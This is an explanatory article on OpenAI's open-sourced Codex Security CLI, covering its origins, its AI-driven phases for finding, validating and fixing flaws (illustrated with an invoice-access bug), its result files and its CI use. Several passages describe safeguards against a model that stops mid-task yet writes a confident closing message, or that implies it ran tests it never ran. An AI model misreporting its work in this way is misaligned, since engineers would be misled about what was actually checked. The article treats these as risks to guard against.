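# OpenAI's open-source Codex Security CLI and its gated scanner

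## What OpenAI released in July 2026

The Codex Security CLI is a program from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that uses an AI model to look for security flaws in software, test whether they are real and suggest repairs. In late July 2026 OpenAI published the program's source code for anyone to read, change and reuse. *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the tool as a beta that requires access. The published code is a client, meaning software on the user's own machine that depends on a service elsewhere, and the AI model that does the reasoning in a scan stays on a provider's servers. *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* explains that a company's engineers can therefore study and adapt the client but cannot make a working scanner from that code alone.

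A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner never meant to allow. Suppose an online shop shows each customer's invoices at a web address that ends in the invoice number, but the programmer forgot to check that the invoice belongs to the person asking. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar can then read a stranger's invoice. OpenAI's instructions for the package, which appear on Socket's *@openai/codex-security* page, include a sample command for repairing a similar mistake, a missing authorization check at line 18 of a file named routes.ts.

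The shop keeps its code in a *repository*, a folder that also holds the history of every change and is often stored on a hosting service such as GitHub. A *command-line tool* is a program that people run by typing a command in a terminal window. The command `npx @openai/codex-security scan .` scans the current folder. An *SDK* (software development kit) lets other programs use the same functions, so the shop's engineers could start scans from their own dashboard. OpenAI wrote this one for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. *CI* (continuous integration) runs automated checks whenever a developer proposes or merges a change. If a colleague later deletes the ownership check from another page of the shop, a scan in CI might catch the mistake before customers do.

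Most companies with a CI system already run a security scanner in it, usually a static application security testing (*SAST*) tool. SAST tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL analyse source code without running it, by applying rules and tracking how data moves through the program. They are good at spotting, say, a form field whose contents flow unfiltered into a database query. The invoice flaw is harder for them to find, because every existing line may be correct and the problem is a missing one. Finding it requires working out that invoices are private. OpenAI's tool uses a large language model to make that kind of judgement. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026), a technical blog post of 11 August, recommends using it alongside SAST, not as a replacement, because the conventional tools are fast, work offline and give the same answer every time.

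OpenAI released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, one of the more permissive open-source licences. People may use, alter and redistribute the code, including commercially, if they keep the copyright and licence notices. According to Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI*, this lets a security team audit the code, stay on a version it has checked, and maintain its own altered copy. The licence covers only the files OpenAI published and does not require OpenAI to supply the model.

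The *Codex Security CLI* is easy to confuse with *Codex CLI*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands with some independence. Codex CLI is the terminal version, which OpenAI calls a "lightweight coding agent" and distributes as `@openai/codex`. The Codex Security CLI is a separate program, distributed as `@openai/codex-security`, that does only security work. It includes its own copy of the Codex software that runs the agent. Users can also scan code without the Security CLI by adding a Codex Security plugin to Codex CLI, so an article that mentions scanning "with the Codex CLI" may mean either program.

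### From Aardvark to Codex Security

The July release gave a new front end to a product that OpenAI had announced nine months earlier, on 30 October 2025, under the name Aardvark. SiliconANGLE covered the announcement that day in *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that watches a repository, reads each new change, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and drafts a patch for a person to review. OpenAI had already run it on its own code for several months, and claimed that it found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories. Outsiders had to apply for access, and according to OpenAI's *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form*, the company wanted a small group of partners who kept their code on GitHub's cloud service and would commit to giving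 feedback.

On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed Aardvark to Codex Security and widened access to it as a "research preview", OpenAI's term for a product it offers to customers while still working on it. ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers could use it through the web version of Codex, with the first month free. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) treated the release as a possible threat to established security firms, a theme that returned in July.

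OpenAI used the name Aardvark publicly from the start, for a cloud service, and dropped it in March 2026. A note that OpenAI added to the Aardvark page on 6 March reads "Aardvark is now Codex Security", and its launch post of the same day dates the private beta to "last year". Three accounts of the July release get this history wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security CLI to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities* describes Aardvark as an internal name for a product that launched in March 2026. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, by the blogger Sébastien, says the system shipped as Aardvark that month. The August post *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* describes Aardvark as the codename of a closed plugin.

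The cloud service needed a browser and a connected GitHub repository, so it could not scan code that a team kept only on its own machines. By 3 June 2026, when *Codex Security Plugin* (2026) appeared, OpenAI had added a plugin for Codex that ran the same kind of analysis on a local folder. OpenAI's *Get started with the Codex Security plugin* describes two ways to use it, a guided one in the desktop app and a one-command scan through Codex CLI. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) already lists a version 0.1.9 for June, which could scan folders without any Git history (Git is the standard software for recording changes to code), resume an interrupted scan and export its results to other tools.

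OpenAI meanwhile built a larger programme, Daybreak, around the product. The X post introducing it, dated 11 May 2026 and reproduced in DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, describes a combination of OpenAI's models, Codex and outside security partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* quotes the company's caveat that the same capabilities can be misused, which is why Daybreak also verifies the people who use them. On 22 June, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that it was expanding the programme with an updated plugin, a more permissive model for vetted defenders, a scheme for security vendors, and Patch the Planet, in which paid researchers help the maintainers of open-source projects repair flaws. OpenAI argued that AI had made flaws easy to find and that the bottleneck was now fixing them.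 The branding has since shifted slightly, and one OpenAI product page lists a "Daybreak Plugin", apparently the same add-on, next to a Codex Security CLI and SDK that keep the older name.

### The last days of July

OpenAI made the code public around 28 July without announcing it. Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, noticed it and started a thread. *Codex Security*, Sébastien's notes on the tool, reports that the thread reached 560 points and 206 comments. Some early users could not sign in, so OpenAI's staff apologised in the thread and released a fix, version 0.1.1. The company then acknowledged the release on X, writing that "Hacker News found it before we had a chance to share it here". In its forum notice, OpenAI called the tool an early release and asked for feedback.

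Published dates for the release span more than two weeks, but OpenAI's post on X narrows the range. X post IDs encode the time of posting, and this one gives 00:35 UTC on 29 July, or 5:35 p.m. on 28 July in California, where OpenAI is based. The code was therefore public by 28 July, Pacific time. Trilogy AI, which published its own security guide on 27 July, dates OpenAI's package to 28 July.

The other reported release dates conflict with what OpenAI's staff wrote at the time. The August post *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* gives 13 July, but a member of the team wrote "We only just opened the repo" in the Hacker News thread, and nothing from OpenAI supports the earlier date. A 31 July article on the same blog, also titled *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026), gives 29 July, but for version 0.1.1. That version fixed problems people had complained about, so an earlier one must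 already have been available. Sébastien, in *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, puts five days between the thread and OpenAI's post on X, but his own notes date the quiet release to about 28 July and the acknowledgement to 29 July. By August, Socket listed fifteen versions of the package, the latest being 0.1.14.

### Who built it, and why a plugin was not enough

The most active OpenAI employee in the thread posted as dangelosaurus and introduced himself as Michael, a co-founder of Promptfoo who was working on the Codex Security CLI. He is evidently Michael D'Angelo, whom The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* names as the company's co-founder alongside Ian Webster. Promptfoo makes an open-source command-line tool that developers use to test their own AI applications, for instance by attacking them with inputs designed to make them leak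 data or break their rules. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March, three days after the Codex Security preview began, that it was buying the company. In the announcement, OpenAI discussed building Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, but did not mention Codex Security.

Promptfoo's team did not invent the underlying system. OpenAI's Aardvark page, which dates from more than four months before the acquisition, credits eight contributors, and D'Angelo is not among them. His team brought experience in packaging such tools for developers and in measuring how well a model follows instructions. The experience in measurement matters because a large part of the published package consists of skills, which are written instructions that tell the model how to carry out each kind of security task. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter writing on behalf of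 the Promptfoo team called these skills an under-appreciated part of the release and said that refining them took billions of tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure a model's work). That figure is the team's own and reflects the amount of testing, not the quality of the instructions.

One reader asked when anyone would use the new tool instead of the plugin, which already ran from a terminal. D'Angelo answered that the plugin suits a developer who wants to scan the repository they have open. The CLI and SDK, he said, are for an organisation that has to watch many repositories over months. Such an organisation needs a stored history of results, a way to recognise the same flaw when it turns up twice, a record of false alarms so that nobody reinvestigates them, spending limits, and a connection to CI. He added that the team had been talking to hundreds of engineering and security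 groups about what to build.

CI is the weakest of these reasons on its own. OpenAI had already promoted the plugin for automated pipelines in June, and OpenAI's documentation covers how to run the plugin's review of code changes in CI through the general Codex CLI. The stored history and the work across many repositories are stronger reasons. A firm with three hundred repositories cannot sensibly hold a conversation with an assistant about each one every month and compare the answers by hand. Trilogy AI read the code and reached a similar view, that the CLI makes an interactive procedure repeatable but adds no new method of detecting flaws.

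D'Angelo described the CLI as using "the same scanner" as the plugin. There, "scanner" means the scan workflow, the ordered steps and written skills that turn a repository into a report, which OpenAI published. Other writers use the word for the workflow together with the hosted model that runs it, and OpenAI did not publish the model. Much of the argument over the release depends on which meaning is used, starting with the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI 'open-sourced' its AI security scanner. The scanner is still locked up* (2026). The article, published on 29 July, claims that OpenAI opened only the command-line tool and kept the part that finds the flaws for customers it approves. It also calls the release a land grab in application security, an attempt to take business from firms such as Snyk, Semgrep and Veracode, and from Anthropic's rival Claude Security, by putting OpenAI's tool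 where Codex's five million weekly users already work.

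## How a scan finds, tests and helps fix a flaw

A Codex Security scan starts with a repository and ends with a report of *findings*, each of them a suspected vulnerability with a location, a severity and the evidence behind it. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* lists five phases in between: threat modelling, finding discovery, validation, attack-path analysis and finalization. The online shop's invoice flaw can go through all five. Suppose the shop's server answers download requests with this *route*, the piece of code that handles one kind of web address:

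```ts
app.get("/invoices/:id/download", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const invoice = await invoices.findById(req.params.id);
  res.sendFile(invoice.pdfPath);
});
```

The first line rejects requests from anyone who has not signed in. The second fetches the invoice whose number is in the URL, and the third sends the PDF. No line checks whether the invoice belongs to the person requesting it.

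The five phases explain the logic of a scan better than the order in which its steps run. In skills.sh's *Security Scan*, a copy of OpenAI's standard-scan instructions in a public directory of skills, one agent audits the code in general while the main agent maps the system's security boundaries. Agents then investigate specific questions in parallel, and the findings go through validation once. OpenAI also maintains separate skills for the first four phases, which engineers can run individually. According to skills.sh's *Security Finding Discovery* (2026), full scans now use self-contained prompts instead of these phase skills. The skills still show what OpenAI asks for at each step, though current scans may use different wording.

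### Threat modelling

A route that lets any signed-in user open any document would be fine on a public notice board, so the route alone doesn't show whether there is a flaw. The scan's first phase therefore works out what the system is for and what it has to protect.

The AI model reads the code along with whatever the team supplies, such as architecture notes or an AGENTS.md file, in which a repository's owners leave instructions for coding agents. From these it writes a *threat model*, a description of what the system protects, where untrusted input enters and which parts the system trusts. For the shop it might read:

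> This is a public web shop where customers sign in to see their orders and download invoices, which contain names, addresses and purchases. Customers may open only their own invoices, but support staff may open anyone's. The invoice number is in the web address, which the customer controls.

The sentence about who may open what is an *invariant*, a rule that the software must never break. Once the rule is written down, the model can look for places where the code fails to enforce it. The document can be short. The sample in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* has four sentences, and the last names the areas to review most closely.

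A mistake in the threat model affects every later phase. If it described the shop as an internal tool used only by accountants, the open route would look deliberate. OpenAI advises teams whose findings seem off to edit the threat model first. Teams can also supply their own, which the scan keeps unchanged according to OpenAI's *Security Threat Model*, so any outdated assumptions in it carry into the scan. In *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, Copes suggests giving the scan concrete rules, since a general request to find security bugs adds little. One such rule is that the code must verify the signature on every purchase notification before acting on it.

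### Finding discovery

With the threat model as context, the model then searches the code for two patterns. One is a broken control, a check that is missing or does not work. The other is a path from a *source*, where an attacker's data enters the program, to a *sink*, an operation such as a database query where that data can do harm. The search produces a list of *candidates*, which are not yet findings.

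Under Tessl's *Security Finding Discovery*, another copy of an OpenAI skill, each candidate must include the input that the attacker controls, the sink or broken control, the likely impact, and the nearest existing safeguard with the reason it fails. In the invoice case, the attacker controls the number in the address, and the nearest safeguard is `requireLogin`, which establishes who the customer is but not which invoices that customer may open. A candidate need only be plausible at this stage, but the skill rules out complaints about untidy code and vague remarks that something needs more checking. It leaves the final severity for later.

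Suppose discovery also flags the shop's route for cancelling an order. The route is safe, but you can't tell that from its own code. It follows the same pattern, a login check followed by `orders.findById`, so a customer could apparently cancel a stranger's order by changing a number. But the `orders` helper, defined in another file, adds the signed-in customer's ID to every query, so a request for someone else's order comes back empty.

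Discovery can also miss a real flaw, which is harder to correct because validation and attack-path analysis only examine the candidates that discovery found. Much of the skill is meant to keep the model from finding a striking problem and overlooking a less obvious one nearby. If the shop had a preview route with the same unguarded lookup as the download route, the model would have to list both, since a programmer could fix one and leave the other open. Many of these rules seem to correct mistakes that OpenAI saw in testing, which would fit the Promptfoo team's account of how much refinement the skills took.

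### Validation

The third phase tries to prove or disprove each candidate flaw in turn. In *Security Validation*, OpenAI asks the model to first write up to five criteria for deciding whether the flaw is real, and then to use the strongest realistic test. For a suspected memory error, that may mean crashing the program with a crafted file or running it under a tool that detects illegal memory access. For a web application, it means a small automated test or a real request to a running copy. If none of this is practical, the model reads the code and traces the path through it.

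For the invoice route, the model could write a test with two invented customers, Ana and Ben. The test assigns invoice 1042 to Ben, signs in as Ana and requests the invoice. The server sends Ben's PDF, so the model keeps the candidate. The same test on the cancellation route returns "not found". The model follows the lookup into the `orders` helper, finds the filter and marks the candidate as *suppressed*, giving the filter's location as the reason. It may mark other candidates as not applicable, or as deferred if the evidence is inconclusive.

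The current version of the skill on skills.sh has the model run such tests in a disposable workspace and prefer the shop's original code to a rewritten imitation. If the model rebuilt the cancellation route as a small stand-alone program, it might leave out the helper and "confirm" a flaw that the shop does not have. A test can also miss a real flaw. If the test database contained only Ana's invoices, a request for 1042 would return "not found" because the invoice did not exist, and a careless reader would conclude that a vulnerable route was safe.

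OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, defines validation as an attempt to reproduce the problem in an isolated environment before showing it to the user. The skill is more permissive. For example, the shop's server may refuse to start without a payment provider's credentials. OpenAI tells the model not to treat such a setup failure as evidence that the code is safe, but to note what blocked the test and rely on tracing the code. A finding can therefore pass validation without anyone running the vulnerable code, so an engineer needs to look at the method as well as the verdict. The skill requires the model to base its confidence on the method and evidence, however alarming the type of bug, and forbids it from implying that it ran a test when it didn't. The model usually follows these written instructions but can still get them wrong.

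According to the package instructions on Socket, a user can mark a finding as a false positive and give a reason, and later scans dismiss a matching finding only if that reason still applies. For example, if validation had missed the filter in the `orders` helper, an engineer could dismiss the cancellation finding by citing the filter. If a colleague later removed the filter, the finding should return.

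### Attack-path analysis

Because a real flaw may pose little risk, the fourth phase uses the threat model to work out who could exploit each surviving candidate, from where and to what effect. The AI model searches the repository for evidence of the route's exposure to the internet, the privileges an attacker would need and any existing protections. Before reaching a conclusion, it must identify the strongest evidence against the finding, such as a restriction that lets only administrators reach the code. It then rates the severity and decides whether to report the finding.

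In the shop, anyone can open an account, and the invoice numbers run in sequence. A customer could write a short script to download every invoice the shop has issued. Security engineers call this an *insecure direct object reference*, or IDOR, in which a request names a record directly and the software does not check whether the requester may have it. Version 1.0.1 of *Security Attack Path Analysis* lists easily exploited IDORs among the examples that often justify a "critical" rating. It suggests "high" for narrower ones, such as a leak between colleagues who share one company account, and neither rating for a leak of unimportant details. The invoice flaw would probably be rated critical, because it lets one customer download every other customer's invoices.

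Under the skill, the model first establishes the facts and an initial severity, then applies a fixed policy mechanically to set the rating. It may not reassess the finding from scratch at that stage. OpenAI presumably wants to prevent the inflated severity ratings seen in other scanners. The skill also requires a "high" or "critical" finding to be clear enough for a professional reviewer to accept without a long speculative argument.

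The scan is weakest when it needs evidence that the repository does not contain. The shop's firewall settings, for example, may be in another team's repository or a cloud provider's control panel. OpenAI tells the model not to reject a finding just because public exposure is unproven, but to lower its confidence or mark the exposure as unknown. The scan may therefore overrate a flaw in a tool that only staff can reach. It may also underrate a flaw in a public service if the threat model wrongly describes that service as internal.

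### Finalization

The last phase checks that the scan's structured records are complete and well formed, and generates a readable report from them. The check covers only the records' form, so the report can still contain a mistaken finding.

The records also include *coverage*, the scan's record of what it reviewed, excluded or deferred, which OpenAI recommends reading before the findings. If the scan of the shop deferred the folder that handles refunds, the lack of refund findings would not mean that refunds have no flaws. The reviewer then goes through the findings, checking the evidence, the remaining uncertainty and the reasoning behind the severity, and dismisses any whose evidence does not support the claim. The findings would omit the cancellation route but include the invoice flaw, along with the unguarded line, the test with Ana and Ben, the path an attacker would take and a proposed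 fix.

### Why the scan does not start from SAST results

OpenAI chose not to give the AI model a SAST tool's alerts as a starting point, though many companies already have a long list of them. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report*, published on 16 March 2026, argues that the hardest flaws tend to occur where a check exists but does not do what the programmer believes it does.

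OpenAI's example is a website that forwards visitors to another address after a step such as signing in. The code compares the requested address with a list of permitted patterns, decodes it (characters in web addresses can be written as codes, such as %2F for a slash) and then forwards the visitor. A SAST tool can trace the address from input to redirect and detect that a check took place, but this does not establish whether an address that passes the check while encoded can become a forbidden one after decoding. Express, a widely used web server framework, had a flaw of this kind in 2024 (CVE-2024-29041) that let malformed addresses get past common lists of permitted sites.

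To answer such a question, Codex Security can extract the few lines that transform the address and run them on many odd inputs, a technique called fuzzing. It can also restate the conditions as a logic problem and use a program called Z3 to search for an input that satisfies all of them. OpenAI says on its help page that the product does not rely on fuzzing. Both accounts can be true if the model first suspects a particular flaw from reading the code and then uses fuzzing to test for it. SAST is even less suited to finding the invoice flaw, because no dangerous data moves through the program. OpenAI classes missing authorization as a failure in which a program assumes something that is not always true.

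OpenAI gives three reasons for not giving the model SAST alerts before it does its own search. First, the alerts could draw the model back to places another tool has already searched. Second, they contain assumptions, for example that a certain cleaning function makes input safe, and the model may only confirm or reject these instead of investigating afresh. Third, if the model starts with another tool's results, OpenAI cannot easily measure what the model found by itself.

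The first two reasons are plausible, since people who start from a checklist also tend to notice what is on it. Scanning the same repositories with and without the alerts would test both reasons, but the post includes no such comparison. The third reason matters more to OpenAI, which has to improve the product, than to a customer who wants to find as many real flaws as possible.

A rule-based scanner is still worth running alongside Codex Security, if only because its results are consistent from one run to the next. OpenAI grants that SAST is excellent at enforcing coding standards and finding known patterns across large amounts of code, and its *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* recommends keeping established scanners in use. Findings from each tool can also improve the other. Once the shop knows about its invoice flaw, an engineer could write a SAST rule that flags any new route calling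 `invoices.findById` without an ownership check, and the scanner would then enforce it on every change with little compute.

OpenAI combines AI with conventional scanners in other products and examples. Since June 2026, its plugin has been able to check each alert in a backlog from other scanners against the current code and sort the alerts into those that need action, those that do not apply and those that need further review. In a worked example for developers, OpenAI runs Semgrep with five rules on files from two deliberately vulnerable projects and has AI agents investigate the results. OpenAI therefore objects only to using old alerts to direct a new search, not to having a model sort them.

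### Standard and deep scans

A *standard scan* goes through the workflow once. Because a language model can behave differently each time, two standard scans of the same code can return different findings. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* describes a slower *deep scan* that reduces this variation and searches more thoroughly. OpenAI suggests starting with a standard scan and saving deep scans for critical systems or sensitive folders. Deep scans cover repositories or folders, not individual code changes.

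In a *deep scan*, several workers independently run a complete standard scan of the same code. Tessl's *Deep Security Scan*, a copy of the current skill, describes a coordinator that merges the validated findings into one report. By default, four workers run at a time, and the scan stops after four runs that find nothing new or after forty runs total. OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK* specifies that the four runs without new findings must be consecutive.

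Repeated scans are more likely to find a flaw than a single scan. Suppose, hypothetically, that one scan has a 30% chance of finding the invoice flaw. The chance that *n* independent scans all miss it is 0.7ⁿ, or about 17% for five scans and 3% for ten. The stopping rule is less reliable for flaws that are harder to find. If only one flaw remains and each scan has a 10% chance of finding it, four scans in a row will miss it about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the deep scan will end with the flaw still in place. A team can reduce this risk by raising the threshold, which requires more runs.

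The calculation also assumes that the scans fail independently, but they are only partly independent because the workers normally use the same model and receive the same guidance from the user. If that guidance includes the false claim that all users are accountants, every worker may skip the invoice route, and repeating the scan will not help.

Repetition can also add false alarms. In the earlier version 1.0.0 of *Deep Security Scan*, the workers repeated only the discovery phase, and the system merged their candidates before judging them centrally. Now each worker validates its own candidates, and OpenAI's instructions forbid the main agent to repeat the validation after the merge. If one worker wrongly validates the harmless cancellation route, it may therefore reach the final report even if every other worker cleared it. An engineer still has to read the evidence, and any area that the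 scan deferred remains unreviewed however many workers took part.

### From a finding to a fix

A scan only reports findings. Repair begins when an engineer reads a finding, agrees that it is real and asks for a patch. OpenAI advises against requesting fixes for all of a scan's findings in one task, because small, separate patches are easier to review. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes an automated CI job that writes a patch for each problem in a proposed code change, but these patches are also small and still go through the team's normal review before merging.

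OpenAI's *Fix Finding*, the skill for this stage, ranks the goals. The patch must first close the hole completely and then preserve everything legitimate users could do before; only after that does it matter how small the change is. The obvious repair for the shop would be to send an invoice only to its owner. That would stop Ana from reading Ben's invoices, but it would also lock out the support staff, who need to open them. To catch this, the skill has a second agent study the legitimate uses of the code before the first one edits anything. A better patch puts the rule from the threat model into one function, here called `canView`, which accepts the owner or a member of support:

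```ts
const invoice = await invoices.findById(req.params.id);
if (!invoice || !canView(req.user, invoice)) return res.sendStatus(404);
res.sendFile(invoice.pdfPath);
```

Where feasible, the agent adds a *regression test*, an automated check that stays in the repository to catch the flaw if it returns. The test signs in as Ana, requests Ben's invoice and checks that the response is "not found". It fails on the old code, which sends the PDF, and passes on the new code. A test that passed on both would not show that the patch fixed the flaw. Further tests confirm that Ben and a support agent can still download the invoice. If no reliable test is possible, the agent must record what remains unproven.

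Another agent then reviews the patch. It receives the finding, the code and the proposed change, but not the reasoning behind the patch or any claim that the tests passed, so it has to form its own view. In the shop example, it might notice that an older address, `/download?invoice=1042`, still delivers the same PDF without the new check. The first agent must confirm any suspected problem before acting on it. The skill allows three outcomes: `fixed`, `no_change` if the code was already safe, and `blocked` if essential information is missing. The invoice repair would be blocked if the repository didn't show whether support staff should be able to see invoices, because the business has to decide that.

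In the desktop app, the patch starts as a separate file and leaves the engineer's copy of the code unchanged. The engineer reads every changed line and rejects the patch if it rewrites unrelated code or weakens another safeguard. After the engineer applies it, Codex Security can repeat the original attack, the regression test and the checks on legitimate use. Even if verification succeeds, the finding stays open until the engineer has reviewed the results and what they leave unproven, and closes it. The same AI system wrote the patch and the test, so both can contain the same mistake. For example, if the system wrongly treated support staff as unauthorized to see invoices, it would write a test that checks they are blocked, and the test would pass.

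## What the published package contains and does

OpenAI distributes the client package through npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Anyone can install it on a computer that has Python and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Trilogy AI read the code and found the CLI, the SDK, a bundled copy of the Codex Security plugin, schemas that define the format of the results, Python helper scripts, and a "workbench" that manages past scans.

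Most of the security knowledge is in the plugin's skills. In August, skills.sh listed thirteen of them. Some cover the scan phases, and the rest handle related jobs such as drafting a security policy, sorting old alerts or writing up a vulnerability. The CLI and the SDK both run these skills. A program calls the SDK's `run` function, follows the scan's progress and receives the findings as data it can sort or display.

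OpenAI has kept changing the commands since July. By early December, users could start a scan with either `npx @openai/codex-security scan .` or the new, shorter `cs scan .`, according to the project's README, *Codex Security*. OpenAI had also added a `policy` command, which drafts a SECURITY.md file to guide later scans, and removed `serve`, which ran a dashboard in the browser.

### From a command to a result

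Trilogy AI found that when a developer runs the scan command, code in the source file `api.ts` selects one of three skills: `security-scan` for a standard scan of a repository or folder, `deep-security-scan` for a deep one, and `security-diff-scan` for a set of changes. The SDK then writes a prompt instructing Codex to follow that skill without waiting for a reply.

Codex starts with a private configuration, so the developer's own Codex settings do not affect the scan. By default it uses gpt-5.6-sol at "extra-high" reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's August instructions on Socket, and the main agent can delegate work to up to eight other agents at once. OpenAI could change the default model or effort, so a team that wants to compare scans over several months would do better to set both itself.

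The developer can add `--dry-run` to check the target and the output folder first. A dry run does not sign in or contact the network, so it can succeed even if the account has no permission to scan.

The package checks for output files after a scan because a language model can stop halfway through a task and still write a confident closing message. It rejects any run that ends without all four required files: a manifest, a list of findings, a coverage record and a readable report. It then checks that the first three follow the published schemas and name the expected plugin and version as their producer. A program using the SDK receives an `IncompleteScanError` if the scan ended before producing its results, and a `ContractValidationError` if the results have the wrong structure.

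In Tessl's *security-diff-scan*, a copy of the skill for reviewing changes, the agent drafts the three structured files and then runs a Python script, `finalize_scan_contract.py`, to finalize them. For a standard scan started by the SDK, *Security Scan* instructs the agent to leave finalization to the SDK. The finished manifest contains a *hash* of each result file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone later edits a severity rating, the hash no longer matches and the export command rejects the file.

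Under these checks, a team can still depart from OpenAI's instructions by using `--plugin-path` to load an altered copy of the plugin, as long as its results meet the same format.

### What a scan can cover

By default, a scan covers the whole repository. The `--path` option limits it to chosen files or folders, which is useful in a large repository where one team owns a single part, such as the billing service. By December, OpenAI had also added `--exclude-path`, which leaves out chosen files or folders. The `--diff` option selects committed changes between two points in the Git history, and `--working-tree` selects uncommitted edits on the developer's machine.

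For a scan of changes, the instructions in skills.sh's *security-diff-scan* have the agent review every changed text file, including deleted ones, and follow the changed behaviour into the code that supports it. Deletions matter because they can create a vulnerability even when every remaining line looks correct, for example if a colleague removes the file that limits failed login attempts.

The same instructions tell the agent not to audit unrelated parts of the repository. If the invoice flaw had been in the shop since its first day, a scan of a change to the product search would not be expected to find it. Copes therefore suggests running one standard scan of the full repository as a baseline, then scanning each new change.

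### The four result files

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `scan-manifest.json` | What the scan examined, the exact version of the code, the producer and the hashes of the other files |
| `findings.json` | Each finding's severity, confidence, location, evidence and suggested remedy |
| `coverage.json` | What the scan reviewed, excluded or deferred, and which questions it left open |
| `report.md` | A readable account of the whole scan |

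OpenAI expects people to read the report, or the same results in the desktop app, and other programs to read the three JSON files. If the user asks, a scan can also create a folder containing a detailed account of each vulnerability and the code that demonstrates it.

The coverage file marks the scan as `complete`, `partial` or `unknown`. "Complete" means that the scan recorded full coverage of its chosen scope, so a complete scan of the shop's billing folder provides no evidence about the login page. A complete scan with no findings may still have missed flaws in the files it covered. For example, the model could read the invoice route, overlook the missing ownership check and still list the route as reviewed.

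A partial scan is weaker evidence that there are no other flaws, but its findings may be just as sound as those of a complete scan. If it found the invoice flaw before it ran out of time, the shop still needs to fix that flaw.

### Checking a pull request

A *pull request* is a developer's proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code. Suppose a colleague at the shop proposes a page that previews invoices, and builds it by copying the download route as it stood before the repair, without the `canView` check. The shop's CI system could run this command on the proposal:

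```sh
npx @openai/codex-security scan . \
  --diff "$BASE" --head "$HEAD" \
  --output-dir "$RUNNER_TEMP/invoice-preview" \
  --fail-on-severity high
```

`$HEAD` is the latest commit in the colleague's branch, and `$BASE` is the commit where that branch split from the main code. OpenAI's own CI examples calculate the split point, so the review leaves out changes that other people have merged since then. The CI job must download enough of the repository's history to include both commits, because many systems fetch only the newest commit by default.

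`$RUNNER_TEMP` is a temporary folder that GitHub provides outside the repository. The CLI rejects an output folder inside the code it scans, which makes it harder to commit a description of an unfixed flaw along with the code.

If the scan notices the problem, `findings.json` might contain an entry like this one, shortened here to a few of its fields:

```json
{
  "title": "Invoice preview does not check ownership",
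  "severity": { "level": "critical" },
  "confidence": { "level": "high" },
  "locations": [{ "path": "src/routes/invoices.ts", "startLine": 31 }]
}
```

The last option in the command sets the *severity threshold*. Since "critical" is above "high", the command fails the check. It does so through its *exit status*, a number that every command-line program returns when it ends and that CI systems read to decide whether a step succeeded. Socket lists the meanings that OpenAI assigned as of August:

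| Exit status | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scan finished, and no finding reached the threshold | The preview page includes `canView` |
| 1 | The scan finished, and at least one finding reached the threshold | The preview page exposes strangers' invoices |
| 2 | The input was invalid, the coverage was incomplete or the program failed | The API key has expired |

Most CI systems mark the step as failed for either status 1 or 2. The shop's engineers should distinguish them, because they need to check the code after a 1 and the scan itself after a 2. A scan that returns 2 may still have findings. For example, if it detects the invoice flaw but leaves another changed file unreviewed, its coverage is incomplete, so it returns 2 and prints what it found.

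Without `--fail-on-severity`, a completed scan reports its findings and exits with code 0, even if one is critical. Incomplete coverage and program errors still return code 2.

The team will probably want to see the finding next to the code. *SARIF* is a standard file format for passing code-scanning results between tools, and GitHub can display its contents on its security pages. A second command converts the results:

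```sh
npx @openai/codex-security export "$RUNNER_TEMP/invoice-preview" \
  --export-format sarif --source-root . \
  --output "$RUNNER_TEMP/invoice-preview.sarif"
```

The export needs no model or password because it only checks the seal and rewrites the existing findings. It needs to run even after a failed check, but CI systems normally skip the remaining steps once one has failed, which would hide the results when the scan found something serious. The sample workflow in *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* therefore sets the export step to always run.

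### Why OpenAI advises starting with advisory results

A severity threshold lets an AI model stop a colleague's work. In its June guide, *Review code changes for security*, OpenAI advises teams to start with comments on the pull request, adjust the instructions and examine the results before making the check compulsory. A later version adds coverage and running time to what teams should review first.

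Findings vary between scans of the same code, which is the main difficulty with making the scan a compulsory check before merging. OpenAI warns that a finding's disappearance does not prove that anyone fixed the flaw. A compulsory check would be unfair to developers, since the same code could pass one day and fail the next. It would also be easy to defeat, because a developer could rerun a failed check in the hope that it passes. In *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*, Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says the tool should decide on merges only after OpenAI has shown that repeated scans of the same code agree closely enough.

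Advisory results have a drawback too, because busy developers can ignore them. The shop could run the check in report-only mode for a few weeks and count how many of the high and critical findings its engineers accept as real. If they accept nearly all of them, a threshold of "high" would seldom block good work, but if they reject half, it would mostly make developers resent the scanner.

OpenAI does not follow its own advice everywhere. The `install-hook` command sets up a scan on the developer's machine that runs before each commit. By default, it blocks the commit if it finds a high-severity problem or if the scan itself fails, so a lost network connection could stop a developer from committing a change. The weekly GitHub scan that OpenAI offered by December reports its findings without failing the job.

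### Scanning many repositories

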